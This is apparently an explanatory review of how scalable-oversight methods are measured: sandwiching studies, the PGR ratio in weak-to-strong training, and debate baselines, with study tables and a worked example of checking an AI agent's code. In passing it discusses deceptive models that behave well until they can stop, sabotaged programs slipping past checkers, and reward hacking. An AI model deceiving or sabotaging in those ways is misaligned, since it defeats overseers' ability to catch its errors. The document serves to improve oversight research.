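In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, along with the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. The assisted participants scored 0.6 percentage points higher than the model, a difference of less than one question on a test of 122. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points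 when the suggestions were wrong.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study and the closest to safety work. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents and conversations in which a model might be lying. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini split each question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The human answer was the verdict of a committee of three raters. Unassisted committees were nearly as accurate as the models, so the study did not meet the original design's requirement that the people be far below the model.

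| Study | People alone | Model alone | People with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Xu and colleagues, low-confidence questions | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
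| Shi and colleagues, subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% | about 63% | 64.5% |

In the last row, the assisted committees did better overall than either party alone, but they were worse at catching the model's mistakes than without assistance, and catching mistakes is an overseer's purpose. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, the committees' accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. In every hundred questions, they gained about seven correct answers where Gemini was right and lost about five where it was wrong, a net gain of about two. With Sonnet's candidates, the corresponding fall in accuracy was from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers did not design these comparisons to establish cause, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change.

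Other kinds of help may do less damage. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, found that people relied too much on an assistant that showed its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Using the AI's confidence to combine its ratings with people's also gave better ratings than either alone. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 such combinations on their wider set of tasks, and even with the best rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source.

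Suitable questions are also getting harder to find. Xu and colleagues dropped one dataset from part of their analysis because GPT-5-mini answered 98 per cent of its questions correctly. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept only those on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent. The studies therefore describe how people perform when the model is often wrong. The reviewer's agent might be wrong only once in a hundred jobs, which would give him much less reason to stay alert.

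### Experts, assistants and participants outside the laboratory

Experts will not outperform a superhuman system as doctors outperformed GPT-3. Cotra addressed this problem in an appendix, arguing that if the same method of helping people works across several ability levels and fields, there is no particular reason for it to stop working just as the model passes the best human. That is a reasonable guess, and experimenters can test part of it by widening the gap between people and model. But once the model surpasses every expert, nobody can score the result, and a method that had stopped working would look the same as one that still worked.

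In some fields, experts already can't score the answers. Bowkis and colleagues expect that when a hard research question is broken into parts, human experts will disagree on some of them, leaving no answer key for those parts. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) offers a partial remedy for tasks that are too broad for any single expert. Specialists supply "complementary labels" by stating only that a particular answer is wrong, and many such labels together give a statistical estimate of the system's accuracy. For example, a cardiologist could rule out a heart condition without knowing the right diagnosis. The estimate still depends on the specialists being right about what they rule out.

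The assistants in these studies were also not trying to deceive anyone, so for now sandwiching results are evidence about honest mistakes. Bowman and colleagues used a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, and it accepted corrections so readily that it sometimes went along with participants' misunderstandings. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to the correct answer and argued for it. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a consistently mistaken model. Cotra acknowledged that her projects were not designed to expose a model that behaves well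 only until it can safely stop, though she expected milder forms of such behaviour to appear first, when researchers could still study them.

The participants also differ from a company's reviewers. Most came from recruitment websites and freelance platforms, and at least one of Recchia's freelancers passed the work to somebody else. A company's reviewers know more about its code, so they may resemble the two people Bowman and colleagues left out. They could be better overseers than the studies suggest, or the assistant could add little to what they already know. But experts can also follow wrong suggestions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent when a supposed AI gave them incorrect readings. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

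### Scoring oversight before anyone depends on it

These gaps are a reason to limit the conclusions drawn from the experiments, but not to stop running them. Scoring human oversight in advance requires people who do not know the answer and some independent way of knowing it. Any experiment with both is a sandwiching experiment, whatever the researchers call it, and this includes debate experiments with human judges. Bowman and colleagues point out that the alternative is to wait until mistakes in oversight have consequences in the outside world.

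Sandwiching may be most useful for finding failures. Raters assisted by Gemini reported higher confidence, and they agreed with the model more often when it was right. A company with no answer key would have seen confident reviewers agreeing with a good model and might well have been satisfied. Shi and colleagues could detect the lost corrections only because they knew which answers were wrong.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out what a developer may claim from a trial that randomly assigns people to use AI or not. It treats a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task, setting and system, not about the effects of AI in general. The results of Shi and colleagues show why, since both of their methods raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a dataset about bias, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26 points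 on a dataset about facts.

The guidelines include a template for a well-limited claim. For the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the claim would be roughly that, among 106 UK freelancers answering two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban, assignment to a list of checks written by GPT-4 lowered accuracy by about one point compared with seeing GPT-4's answer alone. It would also state that any wider claim needs additional evidence. The 2022 experiment does not fit the template because every participant worked with the assistant first and then without it, with no random assignment.

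The framework is untested. According to the paper that proposes it, the framework still needs expert review and pilot studies before anyone relies on it for policy decisions. It is also designed to measure how much AI helps people, so a trial could follow it closely, compare assisted with unassisted reviewers, and still not show whether the assisted reviewers did better than the model alone. To find that out, a company testing its reviewers and their AI critic would also have to record the critic's own verdicts on the same programs, which takes almost no extra work.

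## Performance gap recovered: what the ratio says and hides

Sandwiching experiments report accuracies, so a reader can at least see how often people were wrong. In weak-to-strong training, researchers usually report a ratio instead, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60 per cent, the ceiling 80 and the method's score 75, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the method did no better than the floor, and a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling. A safety case needs a residual error rate, and readers can easily mistake a PGR close to 1 for a low error rate.

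### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the ratio in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They took a small trained model, the weak supervisor, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on one task) using examples with true labels. Its accuracy on test questions is the floor. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels for a fresh set of examples. The student's accuracy is the method's score. For the ceiling, they fine-tuned the large model on true labels instead, and took its accuracy to represent roughly its full capability on the task.

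Burns and colleagues hoped that a student trained on faulty labels would do better than learn the faults, as it might, because a large model may have already learned the task in pretraining, its original training on a huge body of text. For instance, a model that can write complicated code presumably also has some ability to judge whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to draw out this ability, and a rough indication of the task might be enough.

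The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The models answered yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, found the best move in chess puzzles, and predicted which of two chatbot responses a human labeller preferred. The last task, called reward modelling, is the closest of the three to an overseer's job, because developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training.

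On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 per cent when supervisor and student were similar in size. On reward modelling, it was usually about 10 per cent and almost never above 20.

Some simple changes to training raised the PGR. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. For chess, they trained a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before. For reward modelling, they first trained the student on the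 chatbot responses without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points. No method worked in every setting, and they described the methods as proofs of concept that they would not recommend deploying.

They also named two differences between their experiment and the supervision of superhuman systems that could each make the results too optimistic. One is how easily the student can imitate its supervisor's errors. Their large models had not learned to predict the mistakes of small models, and larger students reproduced fewer of them. A future system trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes.

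The other difference is leakage from pretraining. The models' training data probably included human discussions of questions much like those in the tests, so good answers were easy to draw out. Superhuman knowledge may not appear in any training text. As a first check, the researchers used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a stronger vision model that had been pretrained without classification labels. The stronger model still did much better than AlexNet, but one experiment with images does not show how much leakage inflated the other results.

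### The same ratio with different error rates

Suppose two companies each use a small, trusted model to train a larger one to check research code, and both report a PGR of 0.8. The invented figures below show what the ratio could mean.

| | Floor | Ceiling | Score at a PGR of 0.8 | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60% | 70% | 68% | 320 |
| Company B | 98% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 8 |

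Company A's checker is wrong forty times as often as Company B's. The reason is clearer when the formula is rearranged to give the error rate:

error = (1 − PGR) × floor error + PGR × ceiling error

The method's error rate is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 30, or 32 per cent, for Company A, and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8 per cent, for Company B. The PGR only shows where the method falls between two other error rates, so readers need to know those rates to work out the method's own. Even then they have little need of the PGR, because the researchers had to measure the method's score before they could calculate the ratio.

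The ratio also stays the same if all three error rates rise by the same amount. If Company A moved to harder code and its floor, score and ceiling each fell by ten points, its checker would be wrong 42 per cent of the time and its PGR would still be 0.8. Rewriting the formula in terms of error does not remove this problem. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines PGR with excess risk, a model's error beyond the unavoidable minimum, but the unavoidable part cancels out of the fraction.

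### Forty-five per cent from a gain of two points

In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported a PGR of 45 per cent for debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems under a weaker AI judge, with and without a critic arguing against its solutions. Without the critic, the model reached 72.63 per cent accuracy on problems held out from training. With the critic it reached 74.74 per cent, and training on the true answers took it to 77.30 per cent. The calculation is

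(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

Debate training therefore lowered the error rate from 27.4 to 25.3 per cent. Kenton and colleagues say that the absolute effect is small, and they consider it more important in practice that accuracy held up as training continued. A safety case that cited only the 45 per cent would omit this context.

This percentage is not comparable with those from OpenAI because the floor is different. Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's own score as the floor, while Kenton and colleagues used the strong model's score after training with the same judge but without debate. The judge got 66.7 per cent right when it solved the problems itself. With that score as the floor, debate would have recovered 8.04 of 10.6 points, or 76 per cent, and training without debate would have recovered 56 per cent.

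The choice of floor depends on what the researchers want to know. The ratio measures what debate adds to ordinary training if the floor is the training baseline, and how far the student has surpassed its overseer if the floor is the judge's score. Even the recalculated 76 per cent is only roughly comparable with the OpenAI results, because the judge's ability to solve a problem differs from its ability to assess someone else's solution.

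*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) changes both ends of the scale. It reports a "closed fraction", with the untrained model's score as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling. On a single test, a closed fraction of 0.82 means that training removed 82 per cent of the model's original shortfall. A model that failed 50 per cent of the time before training would now fail 9 per cent of the time, and one that failed 10 per cent of the time would now fail 1.8 per cent. This ceiling has no errors built into it, but readers still need the untrained model's failure rate to work out the trained model's.

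### Small gaps magnify noise

The DeepMind gap of 4.67 points is small, so an error of one point in the debate score changes the PGR by about 21 percentage points. With a gap of 40 points, the same error would change it by 2.5 points. The PGR can therefore be much less certain than the accuracies used to calculate it.

Kenton and colleagues give the lower ends of their 95 per cent intervals, which allow a rough test. If only the debate score fell to the bottom of its interval, 73.69 per cent, the PGR would be 23 per cent. Lowering only the floor, to 71.74 per cent, would give 54 per cent, and lowering only the ceiling, to 75.85 per cent, would give 66 per cent. These figures are not a confidence interval for the ratio, but they show that the estimate of 45 per cent is too imprecise to rely on heavily. The real uncertainty is probably greater, since the researchers counted repeated attempts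 at the same question as independent, which they acknowledge overstates their statistical confidence. The ceiling also comes from a single training run.

An error in the ceiling is easy to overlook because it can make a method look better. If the model trained on true answers had reached only 75 per cent, perhaps because of poor settings, the PGR for the same debate result would have been 89 per cent. Burns and colleagues guarded against a related problem in reward modelling. Their extra training step also improved models trained on true labels, so they gave the ceiling model the same step before calculating the ratio.

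A student can also score below the floor or above the ceiling. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained students on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images that differed from those their supervisors had learned from. For 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student did worse than its supervisor, so the PGR was negative. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports reward models that beat the ceiling by 0.11 points on average when tested on the kind of data they had trained on. On unfamiliar data, the same method fell 5.45 points short of the ceiling. The paper gives these gaps in points, which avoids dividing by a small number and shows directly how much accuracy was lost when the data changed.

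### Where nobody has the true answers

All three terms in the formula depend on ground truth. Burns and colleagues used it for scientific purposes, but they note that it will not exist for tasks that superhuman systems solve and people cannot evaluate. The ceiling is the hardest term to replace because it requires true labels for the training set as well as the test set. If the reviewer's company had correct verdicts on thousands of the agent's programs, it could train its checker on them and would not need weak supervision.

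The company might still be able to pay engineers to spend two weeks on each of fifty programs, then count how often the checker was wrong. Fifty programs would be far too few to train a ceiling model, so the company couldn't calculate a PGR. But it would have a direct, if imprecise, estimate of the error rate its safety case needs, whereas a laboratory PGR always comes from a different task.

With a few true labels, a developer can also compute the "outperforming ratio" proposed in *Discrepancies are Virtue*. It divides the avoidable error of a strong model trained only on those labels by the avoidable error of the student trained with weak supervision. A result below 1 means that the developer would do better to train on the few true labels and ignore the weak supervisor. The ratio needs no ceiling, but it doesn't measure safety any more than PGR does.

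Laboratory results may also benefit when researchers use true answers to choose which point in training to report. In the OpenAI experiments, large students often improved at first and then got worse as they fitted their supervisor's mistakes. Stopping when performance on the true labels peaked gave a PGR about 5 points higher on reward modelling and 15 points higher on the language tasks than training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating and do not count it as a method. The DeepMind accuracies are also peaks that the researchers found using an answer key. A developer without a key would have to accept whatever accuracy the model had when training stopped.

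Even a student with a PGR of 1 would have the same error rate as the ceiling. In the DeepMind experiment, it would answer 22.7 per cent of the problems wrongly. In one of OpenAI's comparisons on a subset of the language tasks, models fine-tuned on true labels averaged 82 per cent accuracy, so a student that recovered the whole gap would still have been wrong 18 per cent of the time.

In reward modelling, the ground-truth labels record which response a person preferred, which may not be the better one. If labellers tended to prefer confident answers to correct ones, the ceiling model would learn that preference, and a student with a perfect PGR could have learned it too. This is a problem for a safety case because systematic errors in human judgement are a large part of what scalable oversight should correct.

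### Which errors remain

Two models with the same accuracy can be wrong about different things. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes this point about benchmark contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. Researchers try to undo the contamination's effect, then compare the treated model's average score with that of a model that never saw the questions. If the treatment leaves half of the scores too high and pushes the other half equally far below the clean model's, the averages match even though no question's score has been restored. Similarly, a student could match the ceiling model's accuracy while approving ten sabotaged programs that the ceiling model would have rejected, if it correctly judged ten others that the ceiling model got wrong.

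Errors that a student copies from its supervisor are a particular concern, because a company that used both models as checks would be relying on the student to catch flaws it had learned to miss. Burns and colleagues found that, with ordinary training, the rate at which student and supervisor agreed was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, then the student has repeated a mistake on at least 10 per cent of the questions. The added confidence term reduced this copying, which is a better reason to trust the method than its higher PGR.

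*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simplified kind of student, that training passes on some of a supervisor's errors and filters out others. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from. The supervisor's confidence also matters. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can disrupt a student's learning entirely when the data change.

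A PGR based on accuracy does not measure whether the student is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right in about 90 per cent of the cases where it reports 90 per cent confidence. Calibration matters if the company sends its human reviewers only the programs about which the checker is unsure, because it then determines which mistakes anyone sees. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well calibrated a student can be and concludes that the supervisor has to be well calibrated too.

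Like the overall accuracy of reviewers working with a critic, a PGR doesn't distinguish wrong approvals from wrong rejections. If 100 of Company B's 1,000 programs were flawed and all eight wrong verdicts were approvals, the checker passed 8 per cent of the flawed programs, ten times its overall error rate.

### Comparing methods and citing a result

PGR is still useful for measuring research progress, which is what Burns and colleagues designed it for. When several methods use the same models, data, floor and ceiling, PGR ranks them in the same order as accuracy does and also shows how much room for improvement is left. A two-point gain in accuracy matters much more when fewer than five points are available than when forty are. The common scale also lets researchers summarise results from 22 datasets of varying difficulty in one number. The experiments need no human participants and work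 with any pair of models, so a team can try many ideas quickly.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says weak-to-strong training was chosen as a problem for AI agents partly because it has a single, objective measure of success. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that in this project the best method people tuned had a PGR of 0.23 and the best method the agents found had a PGR of 0.97. The comparison is informative about the methods, but a hurried reader could easily mistake 0.97 for the resulting model's accuracy.

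Burns and colleagues did not offer the ratio as a measure of safety. They wrote that high-stakes use would require extremely high trust, which strong benchmark results alone would not provide, and that researchers would also have to understand when and why their methods work. A developer who still cites a PGR in a safety case should report five other things with it, shown here for the DeepMind result.

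| What to report | Debate training in Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Floor | 72.6%: the same model, trained with the same judge but without debate |
| Ceiling | 77.3%: one training run on the true answers |
| Absolute error | 25.3% of final answers wrong, at the point of highest accuracy |
| Interval | The 95% interval for accuracy starts at 73.7% and is probably too narrow; the paper gives none for the ratio |
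| Kinds of error that remain | Wrong final answers only; a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counts as correct |

The reviewer's company would have to report absolute error as the share of flawed programs that the checker approves, measured on code like the agent's. Under kinds of error, it would have to include whether the approved flaws were harmless slips or could ruin a result. A developer who can report both has most of what is needed to support the claim about residual error, even without a PGR.

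## Debate accuracy gains: compared with what?

Debate experiments usually report a gain in accuracy, which is the difference between judges' accuracy under two protocols. The gain therefore depends on the comparison protocol as much as on the debate, even though it looks easier to interpret than a PGR. If judges are right 80 per cent of the time after a debate, the gain might be 20 points over judges who had no help and 3 points over judges who heard from one model instead of two.

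### Four baselines

The simplest baseline is a judge who sees the question and the possible answers and decides without help. If judges are more accurate with debate than in this baseline, reading the debate was better than reading nothing.

In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer to the judge. This setup stands in for ordinary training on human feedback, where one model presents its work and a person rates it. Researchers usually assign the consultant its answer at random, so when there are two answers, it argues for the wrong one half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it selects as correct.

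The fourth baseline is the score of a judge who has the full source text. It exists only in experiments where the debate is about a text that the debaters can read and the usual judge can't. This score is a ceiling because it shows how well a judge would do without having to rely on the debaters.

Debate's measured advantage over consultancy can depend heavily on which kind of consultancy is used. Suppose a company tries debate on 100 research programs, and its reviewers reach the right verdict on 76. It then tries consultancy, and the reviewers accept the consultant's argument nine times out of ten, whether it is right or wrong. If the company assigns the consultant the wrong side on half of the programs, the reviewers will be right on 50, because they accept 45 of the 50 correct arguments and reject 5 of the 50 wrong ones. If the consultant picks its own side and picks correctly on 80 programs,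 the reviewers will be right on 74, because they accept 72 of the 80 correct arguments and reject 2 of the 20 wrong ones. Debate's advantage is 26 points in the first comparison and 2 in the second.

Judges can be this credulous in practice. In the 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a researcher said that the AI judge in one well-known experiment believed the consultant about 90 per cent of the time.

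Assigning sides is still useful because a future system might argue for wrong answers more often than today's models do, and researchers can only learn how judges would cope if somebody argues for a wrong answer. In both versions of the example, the reviewers accept nine-tenths of the wrong arguments, but the open version contains only 20 of them instead of 50. A safety case should therefore report separately how often judges accept wrong arguments, since overall accuracy depends heavily on how many wrong arguments the experiment includes.

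### Gains when the judge cannot see the text

Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, the reading test from the first sandwiching study. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues gave people short debates about its questions, first with one turn for each side and then with two, but neither version made people more accurate.

Michael and colleagues had more success a year later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They hired human debaters, about half of New York University's debate team, who could read the whole story. The judges saw only what the debaters quoted from it, and knew the quotations were genuine. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies with assigned sides.

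In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy and model judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as the consultants improved. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that the credulous AI judge came from this experiment, which makes the contrast less impressive.

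In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, code, logic and questions involving images. When the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate had a smaller accuracy advantage over consultancy than when material was hidden from the judge, and it did not consistently beat a judge who answered directly.

These settings differ in information asymmetry, meaning whether the debaters have information the judge lacks. Debate showed its clearest gains when they did. One likely explanation is that a judge who has never seen a story benefits from any true sentence quoted from it. Part of the gain would then come from retrieving evidence, and we could learn little from it about whether debate helps someone check reasoning they can already see.

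The reviewer at the AI company has both problems. He has the agent's code but no time to read several thousand lines of it, so most of it is effectively hidden from him. A debater who points him to line 2,140 helps him in the same way that a quotation helped the judges in 2023. But he then has to work out whether the odd way the code splits the data spoils the result, and the experiments with hidden stories are poor evidence that a debate would help with that.

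### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, concerns this second problem. In the experiments, a proposer model solves a problem, and a critic, which is the same model in another role, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model, which sees the problem and the full solution, then judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic. The advantage of debate therefore can't come from a hidden text or from a consultant forced to argue for something false.

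The researchers used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer from examples how one grid of coloured cells turns into another. The ground truth came from hidden tests for the programming problems and hidden grids for the puzzles.

They measured the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies incorrect ones. It penalises a judge for always giving the same verdict. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 41. The table shows the gains in macro-F1 beside the ordinary error rates.

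| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy | Wrong verdicts, consultancy | Wrong verdicts, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 19.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 19.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 30.3% | 19.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 18.1% | 16.9% |
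| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 23.6% | 22.4% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, mostly because their judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It made no measurable difference to the last two, although the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than three to five points. When Elasky and colleagues used a second consultant instead of a critic with the two Qwen pairs, the larger pair's score hardly changed and the smaller pair's fell by nearly six points.

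They explain the split by two conditions, both of which must hold. First, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the gpt-oss pair it was slightly worse, and in the small Qwen pair it was better by less than a point. Second, the judge has to check the critic's objection for itself. To measure this, the researchers had another model read samples of the judges' reasoning and record whether the judge did any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The judges in the three successful pairs did so for at least 91 per cent of their correct verdicts in debates. The gpt-oss judge did so for 82 per cent under consultancy but only 31 per cent with a critic.

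In one contest problem, for example, the correct output for an input of 0 was 1, but the proposer's program printed 4. The gpt-oss critic objected that the program failed on that input. The judge produced a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for 0, and approved the solution with 99 per cent confidence.

Elasky and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and it rests on only five pairs. In each pair, both conditions held or both failed, so we can't tell from these results what happens when a good critic is paired with a judge that doesn't check. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models, and capability may matter in other ways. No person has yet confirmed the reviewing model's labels for the judges' reasoning.

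In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was also within three points of the critic's own score. To know what the judge adds, a developer would have to count how often it identified the critic's mistakes. The same count is needed when people adopt an assistant's answers in sandwiching experiments.

### Mostly one critique

The judges gained almost nothing from the debate after the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed that part, judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict on 94 to 99 per cent of the tasks. The short version cost an estimated 13 cents per puzzle for the Gemini pair, compared with 49 cents for the full debate.

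A developer who cites these experiments to support debate is therefore mainly citing evidence about a single critique. This matters for a safety case like the one sketched by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, where the theory depends on each debater having a chance to expose flaws in the other's argument. Elasky and colleagues tested existing models without training them to debate. They leave open whether rebuttals would be useful in training.

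### How a 14-point gain became a 2-point gain

The first Qwen pair shows how much a gain can owe to its baseline. The researchers judged the same transcripts again with simpler instructions, with a stronger judge, and with both. These are the resulting macro-F1 scores:

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
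| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

The debate score barely moved. The gain fell from 14 points to about 2, where it was no longer statistically significant, because consultancy improved.

The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through a test of its own. This seems to have led the smaller judge to reject sound programs when it had no critic. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for this pair, so they summarise their gains as 7 to 16 points. However, the simpler instructions lowered all of the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it began to return verdicts in the wrong format.

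The stronger judge in the last two rows is the same model as the debaters. Its results show that a company that can use a better judge might need debate less, but they don't help a company whose system is already stronger than any judge it trusts.

An unreliable answer key can also distort the comparison. In an earlier experiment by the same research group on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges approved 30 per cent of wrong solutions when they saw only the solution and 90 per cent after a debate. The researchers traced this apparent harm from debate to the benchmark, where a later review flagged problems in 57 per cent of the tasks. In one task, the tests required three files in the same folder to have identical names, so the key counted judges as wrong when they approved sensible code for it.

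### An audit before deployment

Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers check for the two conditions before using debate. A developer would take a small sample of the work the system will do in deployment and obtain correct verdicts for the sample. The critic and the judge would first assess the sample separately. If the critic did better, the judge would assess it again with the critic's arguments, and the developer would check whether the judge tested those arguments. The developer would not use debate where the critic had no advantage.

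A safety case could cite such an audit to support the premise that a laboratory effect holds for the deployment's model, tasks and judges. The audit would be stronger evidence than results on contest problems, because it would test the company's own agent on its own kind of code. A failed audit would be a good reason to look for another protocol. The company would also have to repeat the audit whenever it changed the judge or its instructions, since for the first Qwen pair, simpler instructions alone removed about half of the gain and a stronger judge removed most of it.

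However, nobody has yet tested whether the audit can predict anything. The researchers found the rule using the same five pairs that it explains, so a real test would apply it to a sixth pair before running the debates. The rule also assumes that the critic will argue in deployment as it did in the audit.

The audit requires correct verdicts too. If the reviewer's company paid engineers to produce them for fifty programs, it could also count how often its judge was wrong after a debate. That error rate matters more to a safety case than the critic's advantage does, but the audit would help to explain it. A low error rate is easier to believe if the critic is clearly better than the judge and the judge clearly checks what it is told. Otherwise, the company may just have drawn fifty easy programs.

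### Human judges and model judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro and colleagues, October 2026) compares human and weaker AI judges on the same material. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror-image molecules, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Five experiments, some of which added group discussion, produced 507 human judgements. In the basic experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read the debate and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent.

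A second look at the question does not seem to explain the debate group's rise in accuracy, because the 80 participants in the consultancy experiment also answered twice, and their accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. But the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, and below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Its final score was only nine points above the consultancy group's, a difference that chance could produce with groups of this size. By a rough calculation, 92 people guessing at random would score at least as far from 50 per cent as the debate group's 57.6 about one time in six.

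Each consultant was assigned a side, so half argued for the false statement. Many people seem to have followed the consultant either way, as 20 per cent switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 22.5 per cent switched from right to wrong. After debates, 21 per cent switched to the right statement and only 4 per cent to the wrong one. The study did not test open consultancy, which would have been harder for debate to beat.

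Consultancy also raised people's average confidence, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. A company that had no answer key and chose the protocol that left its reviewers more confident in their verdicts would have picked consultancy, which did not improve accuracy.

The model judges read the same kind of debate, with these results:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
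|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's rise in accuracy and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's fall just misses significance, and its accuracy fell about as much after consultancy. The small models at the bottom tended to favour whichever argument came first.

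Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Most of these facts were probably in the model judges' training data, so the debaters had little to add and could still talk them out of a correct answer. The human judges did not know most of the facts, so the debaters gave them new information, much as debaters with access to the hidden story did in the earlier experiments. If this explanation is right, the human result is another gain under information asymmetry and is weaker evidence that debate improves reasoning.

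Judges' existing beliefs also matter. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues divided judges into those who accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and climate change and those who were sceptical of them. The researchers found that debate worked better than consultancy, and that models with human-like personas judged more accurately than either people or models without personas.

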